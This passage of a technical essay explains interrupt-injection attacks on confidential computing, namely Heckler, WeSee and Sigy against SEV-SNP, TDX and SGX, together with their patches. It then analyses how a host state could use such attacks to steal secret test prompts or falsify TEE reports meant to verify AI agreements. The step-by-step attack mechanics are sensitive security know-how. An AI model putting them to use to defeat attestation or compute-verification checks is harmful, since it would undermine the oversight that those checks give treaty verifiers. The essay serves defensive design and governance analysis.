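The evidence for TDX is weaker. The team had limited access to a TDX machine and did not develop page tracing for it, so it modified OpenSSH and sudo to wait in a loop at the vulnerable point until the interrupt arrived. Both attacks always succeeded, and in March 2024 the team confirmed that a production Xeon processor also accepted the false interrupt. These tests showed that the guest would act on the interrupt, but not that the host could time it against an unmodified program. Later page-tracing tools for TDX, such as TDXRay, suggest that the host could have done so.

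### Errors that never happened

On SEV-SNP, the host could also forge processor exceptions. When a program causes an exception such as a division by zero, Linux usually sends it a signal. If the program has no handler for that signal, the kernel typically stops it. Some programs have a handler that corrects the error and continues, so a forged exception makes them apply the correction when nothing is wrong.

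For example, a Java statistics library recalculates an average when it receives new data, but keeps the old average if an arithmetic error occurs. Schlüter and colleagues injected 240 false division errors during a test program, which made the library ignore all the new data. In a text-analysis package written in Julia, two false errors produced the lowest possible similarity score for two texts.

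In a third test, the team trained a small neural network and forced one of its functions to return 1 every time. The attack had an average success probability of 41.6%.

These cases are less realistic than the login attacks because the team added the error handler to the neural network and made the Java and Julia programs wait for the interrupt. The team found no applications with useful handlers for the other signals that the host could trigger, such as those for invalid instructions. An attacker therefore needs a program that recovers from arithmetic errors in a way that helps the attack.

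| Target | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH login | 44.7% success per injection | Always succeeded, with a waiting loop added |
| sudo | Always succeeded | Always succeeded, with a waiting loop added |
| False arithmetic errors | Changed the results of three programs | The hardware blocked them |

### Turning a help request against the guest

The same group followed Heckler with *WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024), a more powerful attack on SEV-SNP that doesn't depend on finding a suitable application. It exploits the exception that guests use to communicate with the hypervisor.

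A guest needs the hypervisor's help for some instructions, such as those that access a device or check which features the processor has. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor reads the guest's registers to see what the guest requested. SEV-SNP encrypts those registers, so AMD's processors raise exception vector 29 inside the guest and record the reason. The guest's handler copies only the necessary registers into memory shared with the hypervisor. After the hypervisor responds, the handler copies the answer back.

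The hypervisor can also inject vector 29 itself and supply a false reason. The Linux handler didn't adequately check whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception. If the false reason was that the guest had made a general request to the hypervisor, the handler copied the register rax, the 64-bit version of eax, into shared memory, where the hypervisor could read it, and then replaced its value with the hypervisor's answer. It also moved the guest past the interrupted instruction, as if that instruction had been the request.

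To read the guest's memory, the host makes the handler act as if the guest were writing to a device. The handler looks up where the guest stored the value to be written and copies eight bytes from there into shared memory. While the handler is running, the host injects more false exceptions to substitute an address of its choice and skip the checks that would stop the copy. To write to the guest's memory, the host uses a similar method but fakes a device read. Each operation takes 34 false exceptions, and the host could perform about nine operations a second.

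The host could even replace the kernel's code. Linux marks this code as read-only in the guest's page tables, but those tables are in guest memory, so the host could use its new access to change the permissions. The team demonstrated three attacks:

| What the host did | False exceptions | Page faults | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the keys of an encrypted web connection | 288 | 2,115 | 6.0 seconds |
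| Disabled the firewall by replacing 16 bytes of kernel code | 238 | 1,474 | 2.6 seconds |
| Gained administrator access by inserting 392 bytes of code | 2,891 | 7,796 | 11.2 seconds |

The web server in the first attack used an optional feature that moves encryption into the kernel. The other two attacks targeted basic functions of Linux. After the third, the host could read any file on the guest, install its own login keys and change programs.

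Linux loads its kernel at a random address, but the host found that address from page faults during startup. The small program that loads the kernel always runs at the same physical address, so the first page executed after it finishes is the start of the kernel. One false exception then revealed the kernel's virtual address.

Schlüter and colleagues didn't need single-stepping, because they chose points in the kernel where the guest had just moved from one page to another. In other kernel versions, the same functions may be on different pages, in which case an attacker would have to find new targets or use single-stepping.

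The team also examined other software that handles this exception. Enarx, a system for running programs in TEEs, compares the interrupted instruction with the one that should have caused the exception, and the team judged it safe. Project Oak didn't make this comparison until its maintainers added it in response to the team's report. Coconut SVSM, a security module that runs inside the guest, checked that the instruction could cause the exception but not that it matched the stated reason, and the team could still corrupt a program's registers there. The team couldn't determine whether Windows was vulnerable.

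TDX guests have a similar exception, vector 20, and the Linux handler for it also lacked a check. But TDX doesn't let the hypervisor inject that vector, and the handler gets the details of the exception from the TDX module, not from the hypervisor. The team therefore concluded that WeSee doesn't work on TDX.

### Forged signals to SGX enclaves

An SGX enclave usually has no kernel to receive virtual interrupts. But many enclaves contain a runtime, software that helps ordinary programs run inside them, and some runtimes pass signals from the host's operating system to the program. In *Sigy*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2025) examined 14 runtimes and similar systems and found that 7 accepted forged signals: Open Enclave, Teaclave, Asylo, Gramine, Scone, EnclaveOS and Occlum.

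A hostile host could exploit only six of these. In Occlum, the forged signals came from another program inside the same enclave, which Occlum's designers also treat as a possible attacker. Signals from the operating system crashed the Occlum program without running its handler.

Newer SGX processors let an enclave detect forged exceptions. When a real exception stops the enclave, the processor records the cause in the enclave's protected memory. Intel's software kit checks this record before it runs a handler, so it ignores forged exceptions on these processors. First-generation SGX processors don't keep the record, so programs built with the same kit are vulnerable on them.

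The record doesn't help with signals unrelated to exceptions, such as one thread notifying another or an administrator telling a server to reload its settings. If such a signal passes through the operating system, the enclave can't check whether the operating system forged it.

In the simplest demonstration, the team attacked a web server running in Scone on Node.js, a platform for JavaScript programs. By default, Node.js opens a debugging connection when it receives a certain signal. The host sent that signal once, connected an ordinary browser's debugging tools, and copied the server's private encryption key from memory. Scone can block such connections, but does not do so by default.

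Another attack made the web server Nginx return to old settings. Suppose an administrator adds a login requirement to the server's encrypted configuration file. The host can't read or edit the file, but it can keep a copy of the old version. After the administrator has checked that the new settings work, the host puts the old file back and sends the signal that makes Nginx reload it, which removes the login requirement. For this test, the team had to turn off Scone's file protection, which also prevents the host from restoring old files.

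The team also repeated the Java attack in Gramine. Forging 240 errors raised a classifier's error rate from almost zero to 66% and made training take 3.4 seconds longer. As in the Heckler test, they made the program wait for each forged error.

The operating system can also attack an enclave by choosing when to interrupt it. Some operations must finish before a handler can run safely, because they briefly leave the enclave's data in an inconsistent state. SmashEx, a 2021 attack, interrupted an enclave during such an operation and re-entered it to handle an exception. According to Sridhara and colleagues, SmashEx relied on handlers that did not protect these operations from interruption. The Sigy attack works without this flaw, because even a correctly written handler can do harm if it runs when it shouldn't.

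### What Linux and the SGX runtimes changed

Linux developers fixed the false system call (CVE-2024-25744) differently for the two kinds of confidential VM. On AMD, the kernel now turns off support for 32-bit programs by default. TDX guests keep this support, but the kernel checks the virtual interrupt controller to see whether interrupt 128 came from outside. The team's version of this check added 460 processor cycles to each genuine 32-bit system call.

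The same check wouldn't have been enough on AMD, because an interrupt that the hypervisor injects through the VM's control block doesn't appear in the virtual interrupt controller. The kernel also can't reliably detect a real system call by looking for the two-byte system-call instruction just before the point where the program stopped. x86 instructions vary in length, so those two bytes might be the end of a longer, unrelated instruction.

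False arithmetic errors and other forged exceptions, listed as CVE-2024-25743, are harder to fix in software. To tell whether an arithmetic error is real, the kernel might have to repeat the calculation. Schlüter and colleagues reported that this problem was still unfixed on AMD in March 2024.

The Linux patch for WeSee (CVE-2024-25742) makes the handler check that the interrupted instruction matches the stated reason for the exception. This prevents the host from taking over the kernel, but Schlüter and colleagues found that one false exception could still reveal eight bytes. The handler copies a register into shared memory before the check, so the host can read the value even if the guest then shuts itself down.

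The team argued that AMD should change the processor's microcode to stop the hypervisor from injecting vector 29, since it has no legitimate reason to do so. AMD treated WeSee as a software bug and chose to develop its existing injection controls instead.

Gramine fixed the SGX flaw, CVE-2024-25371, by checking the processor's record of exceptions. Scone's flaw is CVE-2024-29971 and EnclaveOS's is CVE-2024-29970, and the developers of both systems were working on fixes when the study appeared. Sridhara's team concluded that a program that has to accept signals from outside its enclave can't be fully protected.

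### Filters in the processor

TDX blocks most forged exceptions before they reach the guest. The hypervisor can't inject vectors 0 to 31 through the interrupt controller. It can still send a non-maskable interrupt, an urgent signal the guest can't switch off, but only by requesting it from the TDX module. Schlüter's team recommended that Intel also block vector 128, although this could break older software that injects it deliberately.

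In restricted injection mode, one of two optional AMD modes, the hypervisor can inject only vector 28, which tells the guest to check a queue of waiting events. This stops the hypervisor from injecting vector 29 directly, as WeSee does. The hypervisor can still put a false interrupt in the queue, so the mode helps against Heckler only if the guest's software rejects the dangerous vectors. Schlüter and colleagues found that the available guest software handled queued interrupts without filtering them. Restricted mode alone therefore does not support Asad and colleagues' conclusion that the hypervisor can no longer choose what the guest sees.

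Alternate injection mode uses SEV-SNP's four privilege levels inside the guest. A small security module runs at the highest level and the guest's operating system at a lower one. Only the module can inject interrupts into the operating system, because the settings that control injection are in encrypted memory. The hypervisor can notify the module of an event, and the module decides what to pass on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes this kind of separation as a fundamental way to limit interrupt attacks.

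In 2024 the Linux kernel supported neither mode. Linux developers had objected to Microsoft's early patches for restricted injection because a second notification could arrive while the guest was handling the first and corrupt the guest's stack. Combining the two modes could also be slow. An earlier system that used the privilege levels in a similar way reduced the throughput of databases and web servers by 57–85%, and Schlüter's team expected filtering each interrupt to add further delays.

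AMD's newest processors have a simpler filter called Secure AVIC. The guest lists the vectors that the hypervisor may deliver, and the processor drops all others. Non-maskable interrupts need separate permission from the guest. A guest that permits only interrupts from its timer and devices should therefore be safe from WeSee and from both kinds of Heckler attack. However, the hypervisor can still send a permitted interrupt when no timer or device has raised one.

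### False interrupts from real devices

The guest can't block a device's interrupts if it needs to use that device. *Devlore* (Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues) gives two examples of how false interrupts could cause harm on Arm processors. Linux has a counter that adds one each time a chosen sensor sends an interrupt, so a hypervisor could make it count events that never happened. A driver for a wireless chip waits for an interrupt to confirm that the chip has loaded its software, so a false interrupt could make the guest start using the chip too early.

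Devlore prevents this in confidential VMs built on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. When a device raises an interrupt, trusted firmware records it and passes it to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still schedules the VM and sends a request to a second trusted component to deliver the interrupt. That component rejects the request if the record has no matching interrupt. It also checks that the hypervisor delivers the most urgent interrupts first. The firmware prevents the hypervisor from reprogramming the interrupt controller to create false entries in the record.

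Under Devlore, the host can still delay an interrupt by not running the VM. Bertschi and colleagues accept this because ordinary hypervisors don't guarantee when a VM will run either. The slowdown was at most 1% under a constant stream of interrupts and 0.06% in a graphics benchmark. The team measured this on a development board without Arm's confidential-computing hardware and tested the security checks on an emulator. Devlore covers only devices built into the chip or board, whose interrupt lines are fixed. The hypervisor still handles timer interrupts and signals between processor cores.

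### Defaults and attestation

A customer can't assume that every available protection is active. Asad and colleagues still described AMD's restricted and alternate modes as optional in June 2026, and they don't say which kernels or cloud services use those modes or Secure AVIC. The Linux patches take effect by default, but only if the customer's VM runs a kernel that includes them.

| Protection | Default | What attestation can show |
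|---|---|---|
| Linux patches for Heckler and WeSee | On in patched kernels | Which kernel started, if the launch measurement includes it |
| TDX's block on vectors 0 to 31 | Always on | That the VM is running on TDX |
| AMD's restricted and alternate injection | Optional | The setting, indirectly through the launch measurement |
| Secure AVIC | Optional, on newer AMD processors | The setting, indirectly through the launch measurement |
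| Devlore | Research prototype | Which device interrupts it protects |

SEV-SNP's attestation report has no separate field for these injection controls, but AMD stores their settings in the guest's saved processor state, and the launch measurement covers the initial version of that state. If a customer calculates the expected measurement with a protection turned on and the host starts the VM without it, the measurements won't match.

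The measurement can also show whether the guest has a patched kernel if the host supplies the kernel directly at launch. In that case, the measurement includes the kernel and its startup options, which can change whether the kernel supports 32-bit programs. If the guest loads its kernel from a disk later, the customer needs another way to verify it.

Attestation doesn't show whether an injection attack has taken place. The measurement describes the VM at launch, so it stays the same after WeSee has disabled the firewall or given the host administrator access. A guest can also include data of its choice in a report, often a fingerprint of the encryption key that outsiders should use to contact it. An attacker with administrator access inside the guest could request a new report containing the fingerprint of the attacker's own key, and AMD's hardware would sign it.

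## What the attacks mean when the verified state runs the machines

Proposals for verifying AI agreements give TEEs three jobs:

- proving which code ran, on what model and data, and with what result
- keeping the verifier's secrets from the host state, such as signing keys, test prompts and thresholds
- keeping the host state's secrets from the verifier, such as model weights and training data

The attacks threaten these jobs to very different degrees, so a TEE that fails at one may still do another well.

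### What the proposals ask a TEE to do

A verifier trying to detect forbidden training runs mainly needs proof of what ran. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that firmware on each AI chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Attestation would show that the chip was running this firmware. The host state would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. Shavit wanted the system to withstand even government hackers.

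*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips sign a certificate for each job that states which code and data produced a model or which model produced an output. A chip could also keep a secure count of its certificates so that the host state couldn't hide one.

The verifier may also want to test models without revealing the tests, because a state that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests in a TEE that gives the verifier very little output, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", so that the tests can't extract the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds a check that the state isn't submitting one model for testing and using another. The TEE would compute a hash of the model's code and weights during the test,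 and the verifier would compare it with a hash taken where the model is in use.

Researchers have built early versions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in a TEE, as part of a scheme for publishing attested results in a public registry. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google supplied. The benchmark organization MLCommons supplied prompts that no model had ever processed. The test ran in a TDX VM with a confidential H100 GPU, which was meant to hide the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

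These proposals treat side channels briefly, if at all. Baker and colleagues list untrusted operators among the problems and suggest physical monitoring against physical attacks and secure design against digital ones. They add in a footnote that a verifier has more ways to resist side channels on hardware it operates itself. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state, and warn that a flaw could expose the test data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions power and timing side channels and rates TEE attestation of AI workloads as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four readiness levels.

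Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from TDX guests using only the host's powers, without help from Intel. Trask and colleagues, who do not discuss side channels, are therefore too optimistic when they argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break a TEE's guarantees.

### Which attacks threaten which job

| Attack | Proving what ran | Keeping the verifier's secrets | Keeping the host state's secrets |
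|---|---|---|---|
| Page tracing | Threatened if a signing key leaks | Can reveal prompts and some keys | Hardly affected |
| Single-stepping and interrupt counting | Threatened if a signing key leaks | Can reveal keys and fine details of a computation | Hardly affected |
| Interrupt injection | Can change results directly | Can expose memory in an unpatched guest | Hardly affected |

Page tracing and single-stepping threaten the proof of what ran only if they reveal the key that the program uses to sign its results. With that key, the host state could sign any result it liked.

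An attacker who injects interrupts can falsify a result without stealing a key. Suppose a treaty program adds up the computing power used for training, and its error handler keeps the old total whenever an arithmetic error occurs. False division errors of the kind used in the Heckler attack could make the program leave some of that computing power out of the total. The program would then sign a total that was too low, and the attestation report would still correctly identify the program.

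The hardware's own attestation key is a more valuable target than any program's key, because the host state could use it to forge reports for any program. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain that an SGX enclave on the same machine signs TDX reports. TDX attestation therefore depends on an enclave whose pages and interrupts the host's operating system manages. The stepping attacks on wolfSSL and OpenSSL took keys from those libraries, not from Intel's signing enclave, so they do not show that the enclave's key would leak in the same way.

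The verifier's secrets are the most exposed, and their loss can make a genuine report misleading. A state that steals test prompts can train its model to answer them well, and the score in the next report will be accurate but mean little. Test data can also leak into training without deliberate cheating. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. A state that learns a secret threshold can stay just below it. If the program chooses at random which records to inspect, a state that learns the choice early enough only has to clean up those records.

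The published prompt-stealing attacks would need some adaptation to work on a test like the Gemini pilot. TDXRay can locate the tokenizer's vocabulary only if the host sends its own prompts to the model. A double-blind test runs only code that both sides have approved, and the TEE shuts down afterward. But a host state would supply the model and the software that runs it. That software could help the host find the vocabulary by processing a known text at startup, supposedly to check that it was working.

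A careful code review might catch this. But in the pilot, Gemini depended on proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran the MLCommons test with Google, knowingly accepted this gap. Google also ran the cloud service and the service that checked the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the basic design requires. Such compromises may be reasonable between cooperating organizations, but a rival state could exploit them.

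The attacks hardly affect the host state's own secrets, because the state would be spying on weights and data it already has. Its concern is that the verifier's program might smuggle them out. It can guard against this by reviewing the program, limiting its output and controlling the network connection, all of which are easier because it controls the machine.

There are two exceptions. If the weights belong to a company that wants to keep them from its own government, the government could use these attacks against the company. The roles also reverse if the state sends its weights to machines the verifier operates, because the verifier is then the host. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of such a "trusted cluster", with the verifier supplying and running the computers and the state being verified controlling what leaves the building. Information about the weights might then leak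 to the verifier's computers, but the verifier couldn't take it out of the building.

### The argument against relying on a report alone

The case against relying on TEE reports alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The host state controls the operating system and hypervisor.
2. The attacks need little more than that control.
3. Some of the secrets they steal or results they alter would make reports false or misleading.
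4. The verifier therefore can't rely on a report alone.

Each premise is open to objections, and some of them suggest how to design a better system.

### Could the verifier control the hypervisor?

A treaty could require the host state to run a hypervisor that both sides had approved. Rezabek and colleagues show how a verifier might check this. An Intel feature measures the hypervisor as the machine starts and records the result in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Their system links that record to the confidential VM's attestation report. It is mainly meant to show where a VM is running, which ordinary attestation doesn't reveal, but it can also detect a modified hypervisor. They built a working version on Google Cloud.

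The secure boot that Baker and colleagues propose for AI chips is stricter. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and the verifier could be the one to approve it. If the same rule covered the server's main processor, the host state could no longer install a hypervisor built to trace pages or single-step a guest. Blocking such a hypervisor would be better than trying to hide every trace it can observe.

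Both methods need a component that the host state can't forge. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the cloud provider to certify the TPMs and protect the machines, reasoning that the provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from an attack. A host state would not be neutral in this way, so the verifier would have to certify the TPMs itself and make sure that nobody tampered with them later.

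A startup measurement also doesn't show whether someone has since taken over the approved hypervisor by exploiting a bug. The hypervisor would therefore need to be small enough to audit thoroughly. Baker and colleagues consider this feasible, since some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. The attacks assume that the host controls the privileged software, which is true of today's machines, but a treaty could try to change that.

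### What else do the attacks need?

An attacker usually needs a copy of the program to study as well as control of the machine, and a treaty would probably provide one. Trask and colleagues want outsiders to be able to rebuild a TEE's software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, a verifier can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does. But public source code also lets the host state build an exact copy and use it to find the important pages and calibrate its interrupts in advance.

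The verifier can make some attacks harder by accepting only machines with Hyper-Threading off and a recent TDX module. These checks require little of the verifier, but no setting currently stops page tracing on TDX or single-stepping on SEV-SNP.

Settings also go out of date, as happened twice with Intel's stepping countermeasure. Under a treaty, both states might have to review each new version of the TDX module before the host state installed it, and the old flaw would remain open until then. Baker and colleagues note that some hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, so removing them could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

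The same host could also use other methods. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a $159 memory-bus device to forge TDX attestation measurements. Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack can forge SEV-SNP reports using software alone.

### When would a leak make a report false?

An attack matters only if the program contains a secret worth stealing or a result the host can alter. Intel usually answers that constant-time code prevents such leaks. This is a strong objection for signing keys, because a signing routine is small and programmers know how to write one in constant time. If the verifier chose a suitable library and tested the compiled program, the host state might have no practical way to steal the key through page traces or instruction counts.

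Testing the compiled program is essential, because even established cryptographic libraries have leaked secrets. The objection is also much weaker for a program that tests a language model. Protecting its tokenizer adds overhead, and other parts of the program may leak too. A verifier would have to check all the code that handles secret prompts, including code the host state wrote.

Heckler and WeSee should no longer be able to take over a guest if the verifier requires a patched kernel and, on AMD's processors, the optional limits on injection. These measures give less assurance against a new flaw in the handlers those attacks exploit.

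The strength of the third premise therefore depends on what the TEE does. The premise is weakest for a small, constant-time program that records hashes of the host state's own data, because that program's only secret is its signing key, and strongest for a large program that handles secret prompts and reuses them in later tests.

### Would the verifier notice an attack?

Delays might reveal the slower attacks during a long calculation, but probably not when the program only signs one short report a minute. They also wouldn't easily reveal the quieter page-tracing attacks on language models.

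The host state can also influence what speed the verifier regards as normal. It could run the machines slowly from the first day, blaming low clock speeds or heavy use, and then carry out the attack in the extra time. To prevent this, the verifier would have to time the same program on identical hardware under its own control.

Baker and colleagues suggest sending chips challenges at random times and requiring quick answers, to show that approved firmware is always present. Similar challenges might limit how long the host could pause a TEE. However, Baker and colleagues note that such challenges may conflict with keeping a data center disconnected from outside networks.

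Timing checks could conflict with other security measures too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that removes timing signals from a data center's traffic so that the operator can't use them to smuggle out information. This would presumably also remove the delays that reveal an attack, so the verifier would have to measure them before the traffic reached the gateway.

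### Checks that don't depend on the TEE

Reports from current systems don't seem to be enough on their own, but they aren't useless. To falsify one, the host state has to find and exploit a flaw in a particular program. The verifier can make falsification less rewarding by combining reports with evidence from other equipment.

One option is for the verifier to repeat randomly chosen past computations on trusted hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software for running AI models gives exactly reproducible results if the verifier knows certain details, such as how many requests the machine processed together. A host state that had altered a result therefore couldn't dismiss the mismatch as random variation. Both sides would have to trust the security of the verifier's hardware, because it would need access to the model.

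Cankaya and colleagues' design records hashes of all data that enters or leaves a data center through its cables. An auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. The design uses passive optical splitters to copy the traffic and needs no processor that both sides trust, so its evidence wouldn't depend on the TEE.

Power meters are less independent. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who controls the clock speeds, number formats and idle states, and a verifier who sees only the total power. It assumes that the declared computation took place, because a power meter alone can't confirm this. If the verifier relied on a TEE report to confirm it, a false report would undermine the power check as well.

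All three methods help to show what ran, but none would detect the theft of a test prompt, because the spying happens inside the host's own machine and needn't alter any result. The simplest protection is to use each prompt only once. The host state might still learn what kinds of questions the verifier asks, but the stolen prompts themselves wouldn't help it in later tests. For prompts too valuable to use only once, the verifier could run the test on a trusted cluster.

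### How a state differs from a cloud provider

Security researchers usually describe the attacker as a cloud provider, but some have also considered governments. SecurityWeek's report on CounterSEVeillance, an attack on AMD's confidential VMs, mentions state-sponsored attackers, particularly in their own countries.

A host state that wants to break an AI agreement has a direct motive to attack the verifier's program, since a single false report might hide a large training run. A cloud provider has less reason to attack a customer's program, because it would be risking its whole business for one customer's data.

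The state can also repeat the attack more freely than a cloud provider can. A cloud customer who noticed repeated restarts could switch providers, but the treaty might leave the verifier with no other machines to use.

An attack that takes a year may be useless against a short-lived web service, but an AI agreement could last for decades, giving a state time to carry it out. The treaty would probably also require the same approved software on every machine, so one successful attack could work throughout the country. Ansari argues that physical attacks by states don't scale well because taking apart thousands of chips one by one is too expensive. That argument doesn't apply to a modified hypervisor, which the state can copy to every server at almost no cost.

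The risk of exposure is harder to compare. Shavit assumes that a state will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Page tracing suits such a state because it leaves no physical damage, and the state can restore the normal hypervisor before inspectors arrive. This is a problem for Ansari's proposed standard, under which a state could tamper with its chips but would leave evidence for inspectors to find.

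On the other hand, a state that was caught could face sanctions or lose the agreement, while a cloud provider might only lose customers. An attack would also involve engineers and officials who might talk. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and interviews partly because these methods don't depend on technology, though they admit it's unclear how well the methods would work. A state may therefore reserve the attack for violations it considers very valuable.

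### One report a minute

Suppose a treaty program runs in an SGX enclave and signs one report a minute with a version of wolfSSL that has the nonce flaw Dutly and colleagues exploited. They needed 922,933 signatures to recover the key. At one signature a minute, the host state would need about 21 months to collect that many. In the laboratory, the researchers collected them in less than six hours because they could make the enclave sign continuously.

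The wait is long because only about 15 signatures in a million are useful. The host would get one roughly every 46 days, and it needs 12 from the same key. If the program changed its key every week, it would make 10,080 signatures with each key, of which an average of 0.15 would be useful. The chance of getting 12 in one week would be less than one in a quintillion (10¹⁸). Useful signatures from different keys can't be combined, so the host couldn't collect the 12 over several weeks.

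Other flaws leak faster. The table applies the same signing rate to several attacks on signing keys:

| Library and attack | Signatures needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL (DSA), exact stepping on SGX | 1 | 1 minute |
| wolfSSL (ECDSA), exact stepping on SGX | 1,200 | 20 hours |
| OpenSSL, single-stepping on TDX | 170,000 | 118 days |
| wolfSSL, StumbleStepping on TDX | 700,000 | 16 months |
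| wolfSSL, AEX-NStep on SGX | 922,933 | 21 months |

Weekly key changes would defeat the three slowest attacks but not the two fastest. The verifier therefore has to change keys, prevent exact single-stepping and use constant-time code. It should also give each machine its own key. If 1,000 machines shared one key and each signed once a minute, the host state could collect 922,933 signatures in about 15 hours.

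These figures assume that the host state can't request extra signatures. If the enclave signs a report whenever a request arrives over the network, the host can send requests as fast as the enclave can answer them, and the 21 months shrink back to hours. The enclave should sign only requests that carry the verifier's own signature and a new serial number, and refuse to exceed a fixed limit on signatures.

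Restarts could undermine that limit. If the enclave keeps its key when it restarts but has no trustworthy counter, the host can restore an old copy of the enclave's records and submit the same approved request again. Each repetition uses a new random nonce, which gives the host another chance to attack. The program could calculate the nonce from the message and the key, so that a repeated request always gives the same signature, but the host could then average many measurements of the same secret nonce.

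It would be safer to create a new key every time the enclave starts. Trask and colleagues describe a design in which the TEE generates a key pair at startup and includes the public key in its attestation report. A restart then destroys the old key and makes any signatures the host has collected useless, and the verifier can tell from the new key that the enclave has restarted.
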